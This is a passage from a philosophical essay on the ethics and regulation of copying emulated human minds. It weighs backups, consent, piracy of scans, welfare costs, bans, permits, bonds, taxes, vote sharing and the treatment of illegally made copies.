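People who want a copy because they fear death have a stronger reason than people who want to change their appearance, for example by having green skin. Hanson wrote in Extropy that backups would give near immortality to emulations who could afford them. Bostrom and Shulman agree that a person can survive as an emulation, and compare this to waking from a coma.

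But nobody has to run a second copy to get this benefit. In the earlier example of the fire, the emulated lawyer's family started last week's backup, and she lost only a week's memories. A law that allowed only one running instance of each person would still have let her family do this.

A second running copy would protect her less well than the file. After five years apart, it would be no better than a five-year-old backup, and it would have its own life, which it may not want to give up for hers. If she worries that the storage site might burn down too, she can keep the same file in three cities.

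Some people doubt that a backup could save anyone. Kamm (2000), in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, imagines somebody offering to kill her and replace her with a different being who has the same genes and traits. She says this wouldn't compensate her in any significant way for losing her life, because she isn't replaceable to herself. If the restored lawyer is only a lookalike, neither a backup nor a running copy helps her survive, so a limit on running copies still doesn't reduce the lawyer's chances of survival.

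People who trust backups may find that others take their deaths less seriously. Schwitzgebel imagines firefighters who can save either two ordinary humans or two AI persons with seven-month-old backups, and thinks they should probably save the humans. He also points out that if irreplaceable people always come first, AI persons won't have fully equal rights.

A one-instance rule would need some exceptions. If the lawyer disappeared at sea and came home eight months after her family had restored her, both women would have a right to go on living, so the law would have to accept two of them. Starting a backup is the surest way to find out whether it works, so the rule would also have to allow short tests unless engineers found another way to check the file.

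### More work and more company

The lawyer might also want a copy so that she can finish her textbook, answer clients at night and still put her daughter to bed. But the copy would share her preferences, so it too would rather write the textbook than take clients' calls at three in the morning. A program without experiences would make a better assistant because it wouldn't mind the boring work.

Sometimes the original and the copies would all be happy with the arrangement. A composer with ideas for thirty symphonies and time to write ten might love having two copies as colleagues who understood every idea, and the copies might love the work. A limit on copying would be a real loss for the composer, but it would be more like a limit on hiring than a ban on having children.

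Freedom of association protects spending time with people who already exist and are willing. A copy doesn't exist, and can't be willing, until somebody starts it, so this freedom doesn't cover making a copy for company, even though it is the obvious one to appeal to.

A copy that runs alongside the lawyer therefore doesn't fit either of the strongest freedoms well. It is already an adult, so it is not much like a child, and she doesn't need it to continue her life while she is still alive. It is more like an adult sister, and there is no recognised right to create a sister.

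### People who had no say

As Brock notes, some defenders of cloning appeal to Mill's view that people should be free to do what doesn't significantly harm others. But a copy affects many other people. The lawyer's copy will know what her husband has told her in confidence about his health and his family, and whoever runs the server may know it too. The scan also contains her clients' secrets. Her colleagues may have to compete with both her and her copy for promotion.

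But people are often free to do things that upset their families and colleagues. The lawyer doesn't need anyone's permission to get divorced or train a rival, and nobody would let her daughter stop her from having another child. Their distress alone is therefore a weak reason to forbid a copy. The secrets are a better reason for a rule narrower than a ban, such as a duty to tell her husband and clients beforehand and to keep the scan where strangers can't search it.

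Large numbers of copies would also affect people who have never met her. Bostrom and Shulman say that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change the one-person, one-vote rule or regulate the making of such minds. If each copy could vote, a candidate in a town of 20,000 voters could win any election by making 20,001 copies of a loyal friend.

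The copy itself has the most at stake. *Arguments against "Reproductive Cloning"* (2002), a staff paper for the President's Council on Bioethics that did not represent the council's official views, argues that because a scientist can't ask an unconceived child for permission, the burden falls on the scientist, not the child. The philosopher Joyce Havstad argues that the same commitment to liberty that supports a right to clone also requires attention to the psychological harm a clone might suffer. Similarly, if the lawyer's freedom to run her own life matters, her copy's freedom to do the same matters too.

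Brock discusses the philosopher Hans Jonas's view that cloning would harm a clone by taking away its sense of freely making its own life, because an older twin had already lived a life with the same genes. Brock replies that genes don't determine a life, so the clone's future is open even if the clone believes otherwise. A copy made from today's scan is better off than a clone in one way, because nobody has yet lived the next forty years of the lawyer's life. But a copy from a backup made when she was twenty would meet an older woman who had already made many of the choices it was looking forward to.

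Brock also suspects that such burdens would be worse for someone who might run into an identical twin anywhere, and he thinks this could justify a strict limit on the number of clones made from one person. The firm's fifty draftswomen would see each other every day.

### Theft of a mind

Reproductive liberty also protects people who don't want to reproduce. *Therapeutic cloning and reproductive liberty* treats both forcing someone to have a child and preventing someone from having one as wrongs. The staff paper applies this to cloning. Almost any cell might be enough to make a clone, so somebody could clone people without their knowledge and in effect force them to reproduce. Brock holds that nobody should be cloned without consent. Robertson also thinks consent is needed, but he denies that people own their DNA as intellectual property, because they put no creative effort into it.

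The lawyer has a better claim to own her scan, since she spent years learning the contract law in it. But the worst part of losing it is the loss of privacy, which ownership doesn't capture. A thief could run the scan and ask it about her passwords, her marriage and everything she has never told anyone.

According to Hanson, pirates would have to steal an emulation only once to run millions of copies in hidden places and torture them into working as slaves. He expects emulations to be somewhat paranoid as a result. They might prefer physical bodies, with skulls that destroy their contents if anybody breaks in. Without strong encryption, they might also be afraid to travel by transmission.

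This fear conflicts with the wish for backups. Suppose each storage site has a 1% chance a year of burning down and a 1% chance of a theft, and these events are all independent. If the lawyer uses three sites instead of one, her chance of losing every file to fire in a year falls from 1% to one in a million, but the chance of at least one theft rises from 1% to almost 3%. Given what pirates might do, many people would prefer a single well-guarded file, or would encrypt the files and keep the key somewhere else.

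Bostrom and Shulman write that for digital minds, software piracy can be "tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". This is a much better comparison than music piracy, because it counts the copies as victims. Illegally downloading a song wrongs only the musician, but running a stolen copy of the lawyer wrongs both her and the copy, who remembers her home and can't go there. Piracy would be harder to discover than kidnapping, though, because the lawyer would still be at home and her family wouldn't notice anything wrong.

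Piracy would also harm the draftswoman's authorized copies. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group of copies might earn their living from the intellectual property they embody, so a single theft could ruin them all. If pirates sold the draftswoman's work at half price, the firm might no longer need the fifty copies it employs.

Even the rescued copies might not get equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to discourage people from making them. The town of 20,000 voters would need a rule like this. But the rule would take votes away from kidnapping victims, who, as argued earlier, may also have little claim to support from the lawyer.

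### Laws about voices and faces

Existing laws on digital replicas deal with imitations. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects people's names, likenesses and voices from unauthorised use. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised imitations. In the US Congress, the NO FAKES bill, which its sponsors reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide and limit licences granted by living people to ten years. In 2025 the Danish government proposed amending copyright law to let people object to realistic digital imitations of their faces, voices and bodies.

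These measures protect the person imitated. That makes sense for a chatbot with the lawyer's voice, which presumably has no interests of its own, but it would work badly for a real copy. A pirate whose hidden copies of the lawyer review documents in silence might not break these rules at all, because he never shows anyone her face or voice. Yet the lawyer might be able to stop a free copy from phoning a client, because it would speak in a computer-generated voice exactly like hers. The usual remedy is to take the fake down, which is harmless for a video but would kill someone if applied to a copy.

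Tech Policy Press' *digital twins demand a new social contract* proposes combining legal rights with ethical conditions put forward in 2024 by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm. Danaher and Nyholm discuss *digital duplicates*, by which they mean partial recreations of real people, such as a chatbot trained on somebody's writing. They think it is permissible to make and use one if it meets five conditions:

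- The person duplicated gives informed consent and can withdraw it later.
- The duplicate does at least a little good.
- People who deal with it know what it is.
- Somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
- The situation doesn't call for the real person.

A busy husband who sent his duplicate to chat with his wife every evening would fail the last condition. Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five is enough, so a duplicate that fails one may still be permissible. They suspect that reducing the risks is the hardest condition to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy.

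In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (2026), Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, including Nyholm and Schwitzgebel, also want to judge duplicates by their harms and by whether the use is proportionate. They would give other values, such as permission and transparency, different weight in different fields, such as medicine and entertainment. They recommend treating duplicates as tools for particular contexts.

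The lawyer's copy isn't a tool, so these conditions would have to change to apply to it. Its own consent would matter as well as hers, and the risks to reduce would include risks to the copy. Her right to withdraw consent is the hardest condition to adapt. If she changes her mind about a chatbot, somebody can switch it off, but she can't have a running copy deleted, or the backups it keeps for its own survival. She can still forbid anyone to start another copy and demand the deletion of her stored scans.

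## Bans, quotas, bonds and taxes on copying

Suppose an emulated woman wants the largest family she can have. Her copies would share this wish, so they would copy themselves too. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use a case like this to show how two norms could conflict: people are free to decide how many children to have, and society, at least in rich and middle-income countries, must provide for children whose parents can't or won't. These norms rarely conflict in human families, because children arrive slowly and most parents stop after a few. The woman's clan would go on copying until its members couldn't pay for electricity and computers. If a welfare system then kept them alive, they could keep copying themselves at public expense.

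### How fast the money runs out

If the clan doubles every hour, it has about 16.8 million (2²⁴) members after a day. Real growth would be slower, because factories have to build the computers first. But even if the clan doubled only once a month, it would reach that size in two years.

Suppose a country divides a yearly fund of $1 trillion equally among its 10 million residents, who get $100,000 each. If 90 million copies join them, everyone gets $10,000. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe two ways of dividing such a fund that both go badly for biological people. As copies multiplied, equal payments would fall below what a human needs to live, towards the smaller amount a digital mind needs. If the state instead spent each dollar where it did the most good, it might pay for a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

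*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that fair treatment doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits only to disabled people, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else. A state could likewise pay humans more than digital minds if humans need more. The post also notes that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to keep.

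The point about fairness seems right, but paying copies less would only briefly delay the fund reaching its limit. Suppose a human needs $20,000 a year and a copy needs $2,000. If the state pays everyone $20,000, the fund can support 40 million copies as well as the 10 million residents. If it pays each copy only $2,000, the fund can support 400 million copies. A clan that doubles every hour grows tenfold in about three hours and twenty minutes.

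Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that if the population outgrows the economy, uploads will either die or lose some of their freedom to copy. Poor copies could instead run slowly or pause, but running at a tenth of the speed also reduces what a copy needs by at most a factor of ten, so it postpones the problem by the same three hours and twenty minutes. Some limit on copying therefore seems unavoidable if society guarantees every copy a living.

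### A ban, or one running instance of each person

A total ban on emulating people would protect wages, elections and public funds, and no copy would wake up destitute. But it would also stop the lawyer's family from restoring her after a fire. If emulation really is a way to survive, preventing it would do very serious harm.

Governments have already tried to ban human cloning. In January 1998, less than a year after the announcement of Dolly the sheep, the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It wouldn't cover the lawyer's copy, which has no genes. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration calling on states to prohibit human cloning, by a vote of 84 to 34 with 37 abstentions. Many of the countries that opposed it wanted to allow cloned embryos for medical research. Governments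 found it easy to condemn cloned babies, which few people wanted, but much harder to agree on a ban that threatened something useful. A ban on digital copies would probably meet the same difficulty, because copies of a good worker would be worth money from their first day.

Hanson expects that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would eventually develop emulations despite a ban. Computers would be cheaper by then, so the first emulations could run faster and copy themselves at lower cost. Copies of a few people emulated early might then take an even larger share of the jobs. This is a good argument against a ban that only delays copying, but not against one that lasts.

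In *Downloading Consciousness*, a Stanford student project, Inafuku, Lampert and colleagues suggest a milder rule prohibiting several active copies of the same person. It would limit the clan to one member but still allow people to restore a backup after a death. It would also make emulated workers much more expensive, because firms would lose the saving on scans that Kent noted. If a scan cost $1 million, a firm that wanted fifty emulated lawyers would have to spend $50 million on scans instead of $1 million. Other lawyers would face less competition, but someone like the composer who wanted two copies as colleagues could not have them.

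The rule needs a definition of "the same person". Otherwise, a firm might edit the draftswoman's taste in music and claim that the result was someone new. Inafuku and colleagues specify copies that share the same history, which would close this loophole, though a determined firm might then edit her memories too. Short-lived copies are another problem. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a being who splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges them on Wednesday into one individual with all their memories. A strict rule would forbid this, even though no additional people would need support after the merge.

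### Permits

Quotas would allow some copying, but a fixed allowance per person doesn't work if every copy gets one too. Suppose the clan's founder and each of her copies may make only two copies in a lifetime, and all do so within an hour. After a day there would be more than 33 million of them, compared with 25 if the allowance were one copy each.

The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable birth licences for humans in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964). Each girl approaching adulthood would receive certificates for about 2.2 children, divided into tenths, and a woman who collected ten tenths could have one child. A similar scheme for copies would require the state to fix the total number of permits instead of giving each newcomer a full set. A country of 100 million people that wanted 2% growth could issue two million permits a year. Each person would get a fiftieth of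 a permit, which they could sell or pool with others, and fifty of these shares would allow one copy.

In the earlier example, the right to make a copy was worth up to $380,000 when copies earned $60,000 a year. If a maker paid that much for a permit, each person's one-fiftieth share would be worth $7,600 a year, which would be useful compensation for people whose wages were falling.

Boulding expected that trade in licences to have children would reduce inequality, because the rich would spend their money on children and the poor would earn money by selling licences. Trade in copying permits could increase inequality instead, because a copy can repay its maker, and people who could afford permits might get richer.

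Permits would do little to help the copies. A firm that paid $380,000 for a permit would try to recover the money from the copy's wages, and the copy would still live on $40,000. People who wanted a copy for companionship would also have to outbid firms.

### Bonds

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that people who could reproduce very quickly might have to post a bond before creating offspring, large enough to meet the offspring's needs. They don't work out the details. The lawyer might deposit $20,000 with a bank, enough for eight months at the $2,500 a month used earlier. If her copy had no income, the bank would pay its host. Once the copy could support itself, she would get the rest back. A grant would belong to the copy even if it didn't need the money.

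In the earlier example, copies needed an average of $4,250 each, so the lawyer would expect to get back $15,750. If she didn't have $20,000 to deposit, an insurer might post the bond for a fee of perhaps $5,000. The insurer would have good reason to check her plans first.

A bond would soon limit the clan's growth. If its founder had $400,000 and her copies owned nothing, she could post bonds for twenty copies. Nobody in the clan could post another until some of those copies had found work. The clan could then grow only as fast as its members could support themselves.

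Insurance works badly when all the copies lose their work together. A thousand copies of the lawyer have the same skills, so a program that drafted contracts more cheaply could put all of them out of work in the same week. The insurer might then owe $20 million. Eight months of support might also be too short. At 5% interest, a $600,000 bond would pay $2,500 a month indefinitely, but few people could deposit that much.

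A dishonest maker could hire the copy for a few months, get the bond back and then fire it. The bank should therefore count only wages from an employer unconnected with the maker. Even if no one cheated, the bond wouldn't do much for other workers, because a maker who expects to get most of it back can still make a profit when wages are low.

### A test of whether the life will be adequate

A copy can have enough money and still have a terrible life. Bostrom and Shulman want a rule against making minds whose lives wouldn't be adequately good, whether because of bad treatment or flaws in the minds themselves.

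The philosopher Hugh LaFollette defended a similar rule for humans in *Licensing Parents* (1980):

1. Society should license an activity if it can harm others, if doing it safely requires competence, and if there is a reasonably reliable test of that competence.
2. Raising children meets these conditions.
3. So society should license parents.

He wanted to exclude only people who were likely to abuse or neglect a child, and he pointed out that adoptive parents already have to pass such checks. An obvious objection is that nobody can predict well enough who will be a bad parent. Prediction should be easier for copies, because if the firm already runs fifty copies of its draftswoman, an official can ask them about their lives before licensing the fifty-first.

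*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards that an official could use. A sentient digital mind would have to be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say if it wanted to leave its current circumstances. The paper also suggests considering a ban on simulating any living person without consent. These standards are easier to apply than a judgment about whether living on $40,000 and working twelve hours a day is good enough. Officials making that judgment might enforce their own tastes.

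They would also make mistakes. Suppose that 1% of a million proposed copies would have bad lives, and that the test is right 95% of the time. It would prevent 9,500 bad lives, let 500 through and block 49,500 good ones. So many wrongful refusals would be intolerable if the applicants were would-be parents. They matter less for copies, because people have a weaker claim to make a second running instance of themselves than to have a child, and copies that are never made don't suffer. A strict test is therefore easier to justify for copies, though anyone who thinks it good to create happy people will still count the 49,500 as a serious loss.

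The first copy of a person is the hardest to judge because there is no earlier copy to ask. A trial run doesn't solve this, because the trial copy is already someone, and its maker would have to support it even if the trial went badly.

### A tax instead of a ban

Hanson would rather tax emulations and copies than forbid them, and give the revenue to people who would otherwise lose out. He thinks total wealth would grow more slowly under such a tax than with untaxed copying, but faster than without emulations.

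In the earlier wage illustration, a worker who owns nothing but her skills earned $82,000 before copying and $41,000 after copying with no effective support duty. If the state charges $10,000 a year for each copy and divides the money among the original workers, copying stops when the wage falls to $51,000, which covers a copy's living costs of $40,000, the maker's return of $1,000 and the tax. There are then about 3.2 copies for each original worker, so each original worker gets about $31,600 from the tax. Her total income is about $82,600, slightly more than before copying. Owners of capital also gain, earning about $106,000 for each original worker, compared with $41,000 before copying.

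This supports Hanson's claim that copying could leave almost everyone better off. But each copy would live on $40,000 while $10,000 of its wages went every year to people with at least twice as much. Hanson admits that, if each copy is counted as a separate person, the tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich. A heavy enough tax might also provoke the revolt he warned of, since he thinks economic classes are more likely to rebel when society sharply separates them.

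In this illustration the copies would live on $40,000 even without the tax, and owners of capital would bear most of its cost because they would have fewer workers. The copies might still ask why none of the money went to them. If wages later fell to $45,000, a copy would have $35,000 left after the tax, $5,000 less than it needs. At 5% interest, a single charge of $200,000 when the copy is made would be worth as much to the state as the tax. It would also shift this risk to the maker, provided the maker couldn't pass the charge on to the copy as a debt.

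| Rule | Mainly protects | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Workers, voters and public funds | Nobody can survive as an emulation | Copying moves abroad |
| One running instance | Workers, voters and public funds | People can't work alongside their own copies | Firms edit copies so that they count as new people |
| Tradable permits | Workers, and whoever receives the permits | People who want a copy for company must outbid firms | The copy has to repay the price of its permit |
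| Bond | The copy and public funds | Makers must tie up savings or buy insurance | Many similar copies lose their jobs at once |
| Adequate-life test | The copy | Officials block some good lives | Officials misjudge what a good life is |
| Tax | People whose wages fall | There are fewer copies, and poor copies pay richer people | Copies resent it, and makers move to low-tax countries |

A country would probably need at least one measure that mostly protects the copy, such as a bond or a life test, and at least one that mostly protects everyone else, such as permits or a tax.

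### Whether people would accept such limits for themselves

Few people would accept rules like these for human parents, but Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably limit how fast people did this, because a few people could otherwise have enough children to bankrupt the welfare system. If that limit would be acceptable for humans, a similar one may be acceptable for digital minds.

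Limits on human births have led to serious abuses. During India's state of emergency in the 1970s, officials sterilised millions of people, many of them under heavy pressure. China's one-child policy (about 1980 to 2015) led to forced abortions and sterilisations. A limit on copying wouldn't require this kind of violence, because officials would only need to stop people from running a stored file. But officials with a numerical target might still be harshest towards the people least able to resist.

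The thought experiment also leaves out who makes the rule. If everyone had a garden reactor, voters would be limiting themselves, whereas a biological majority could limit emulations without giving up anything of its own. The comparison would be more convincing if emulations helped to write the rule.

Zack Davis has criticised Bostrom and Shulman's later propositions for treating digital minds too much like people who need slightly adapted human rights. He argues that ideas such as consent and exploitation developed among creatures that evolved to suffer under coercion, and that designed minds may have quite different needs. He imagines programs trained to campaign for a politician that keep posting after the election. Being unable to post might feel to them like being unable to breathe. Davis thinks the problem is that their makers gave them a goal that nobody now wants them to pursue, and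 that a debate about their freedom of speech would miss this.

This is a good reason to be careful about comparing designed minds with human parents. The objection is much weaker for the lawyer's copy, which has ordinary human needs. Shulman and Bostrom also advise caution with minds that aren't exact duplicates of a human one. Davis's point would apply again if a firm edited the draftswoman until she badly wanted to fill the world with copies of herself. A limit on copying would then make her miserable, and it would have been better to forbid the edit.

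### One vote for an originator and her copies

Shulman and Bostrom think people who could copy themselves would also need different voting rules. One possibility is that anyone who makes copies has to share a single vote with them. If the lawyer made three copies, the four of them would each have a quarter of a vote. In the earlier town of 20,000 voters, the candidate's friend and his 20,001 copies would have one vote between them, so making the copies wouldn't affect the election.

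The objection is that equal persons would then have unequal votes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that a mind built like an ordinary adult's would seem to have a similar interest in taking part in politics. Schwitzgebel argues that if every copy gets a full vote, people can divide themselves to win elections, but if all the copies share one vote, those who want independent lives have too little say. They could avoid this by merging with the others, but that might be much like dying.

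How many votes the copies should get depends partly on what votes are for. If elections collect people's independent judgments, a thousand copies on their first day add almost nothing to the lawyer's own judgment, and one vote for all of them is about right. But people also vote to protect their interests, and each copy could lose its home if the town raised the price of electricity.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, discuss John Rawls's view that everyone who has certain moral capacities to a minimum degree is an equal, even if some people have them to a much greater degree. By this standard the copy is the lawyer's equal. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also think that artificial persons could differ from humans in their identity and in what they need to survive, which would make identical treatment hard to justify. The ability to create a thousand voters overnight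 seems to be such a difference, but it matters less as the copies build separate lives.

Vote sharing could also help a thief. If every new copy reduced the lawyer's share, a political opponent could steal her scan, run a thousand hidden copies and leave her with almost no vote. So only copies she agreed to make should reduce her share.

Human parents can also create voters, but they have to wait about eighteen years, and their children may disagree with them. Copies could share the originator's vote for the same period and then each get a full vote. This would prevent people from winning an upcoming election by copying themselves, without permanently denying copies a full vote. A group of copies could still eventually outvote everyone else, so the country would also need to limit how many copies people make.

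### Copying abroad and in secret

A maker who dislikes one country's rules can send the file to another country. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes a description of companies run by algorithms that could set up in a new jurisdiction in as little as an hour and for as little as $70. If such a company had copies in three jurisdictions, shutting down one would not affect the others. The same would be true of a firm that ran copies of a draftswoman in three countries. Bostrom and Shulman prefer multilateral rules, because if only the most conscientious countries or firms adopted strict rules, they could be unable to compete.

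Hidden copies are harder to regulate. Bostrom and Shulman think society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, even if this means monitoring private computers. They suggest that a digital mind could do the inspections, with full access to the computer. It would report whether it had found a crime, then discard its memories of the inspection. If its source code were public, anyone could check how it worked.

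This would protect privacy much better than a human inspector who takes notes. But the lawyer's copy has its thoughts on the computer as well as its files, and many people would hate a stranger reading their minds even if the stranger forgot everything by evening. The same inspector could also search for dissidents if the government defined dissent as a crime. And if the inspector is a person, inspections would routinely erase part of a person's life.

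At first, enforcement might not have to go this far. On 2025 hardware, a single human-scale emulation would need thousands of leading chips for its memory alone, so officials could look for hidden copies by tracking chip sales and electricity use, without searching homes. This would become harder as hardware improved, and Bostrom and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

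Fines would have to be large. In the earlier example, a hidden copy that did $46,000 worth of work a year earned its maker a $6,000 profit. If officials found 5% of such copies each year, the fine would have to be over $120,000 to make the business unprofitable. Many thieves couldn't pay that much, so officials might also have to fine hosts who knowingly rented them computers.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registration system for AI agents that would register every copy as soon as it is made. A person responsible for an unregistered copy could be liable for anything it did. Registered agents could have to report the copy, and it would be harder for the copy to get what it needed from them. This may be sensible for software tools, but if an unregistered copy of the lawyer couldn't rent a computer, it could die because its maker had broken the law.

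### What society owes to copies made illegally

China's birth limits show how a law can punish children for what their parents did. At the 2010 census, about 13 million people in China had no household registration, many because their parents had broken the limits. Without registration, they had trouble going to school or getting medical care. As the one-child policy ended, the government ordered officials to register them.

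A copy that a thief starts is as innocent as a legal one, and the crime doesn't lower its moral status. Police who find such a copy should therefore move it to a safe host and give it the same start that a legal copy gets. The thief should pay for this if he can. If he can't, the state could use money from copying permits or taxes instead of charging the person who was copied, who is also a victim.

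It is less clear what to do if the lawyer exceeded the limit herself, because the copy remembers deciding to do it. A court might reasonably fine both. But switching off the copy would be a death sentence for a licensing offence, and the lawyer would face nothing comparable.

Treating illegal copies generously could encourage people who want more copies of themselves to break the law. The clan's founder might willingly pay a fine if the state then supported her thousand illegal copies, who would share her wish for more. Bostrom and Shulman point out that personal punishment may not deter minds that will sacrifice themselves for a collective goal, so the law may have to block the goal itself. Under the permit scheme, the state could support the thousand copies but cancel the clan's next thousand permits. The clan's 1,001 members would each be due a fiftieth of a permit per year, so they would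 have to wait about fifty years to make another copy, unless they bought permits from others, which the state could also forbid.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies. The eighteen-year delay could also serve as that limit, and it would be less harsh than a permanent loss of the vote. A stolen copy could wait for its own vote while the lawyer kept a full one.

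If police found millions of copies at once, the state might be unable to run all of them at normal speed. It could run them slowly, or pause some, ideally after asking for volunteers, and restart them as money became available. Both options would do some harm (a paused copy could lose touch with everyone it knew, for example), but both would be better than deletion.

The police could delete any files that nobody had run, if the lawyer asked. A rescued copy might want to stop running for good, perhaps because its captors had restarted it many times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a possible right to leave certain conditions permanently, and a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. To respect a copy's choice to stop, the police would have to delete its backups too.
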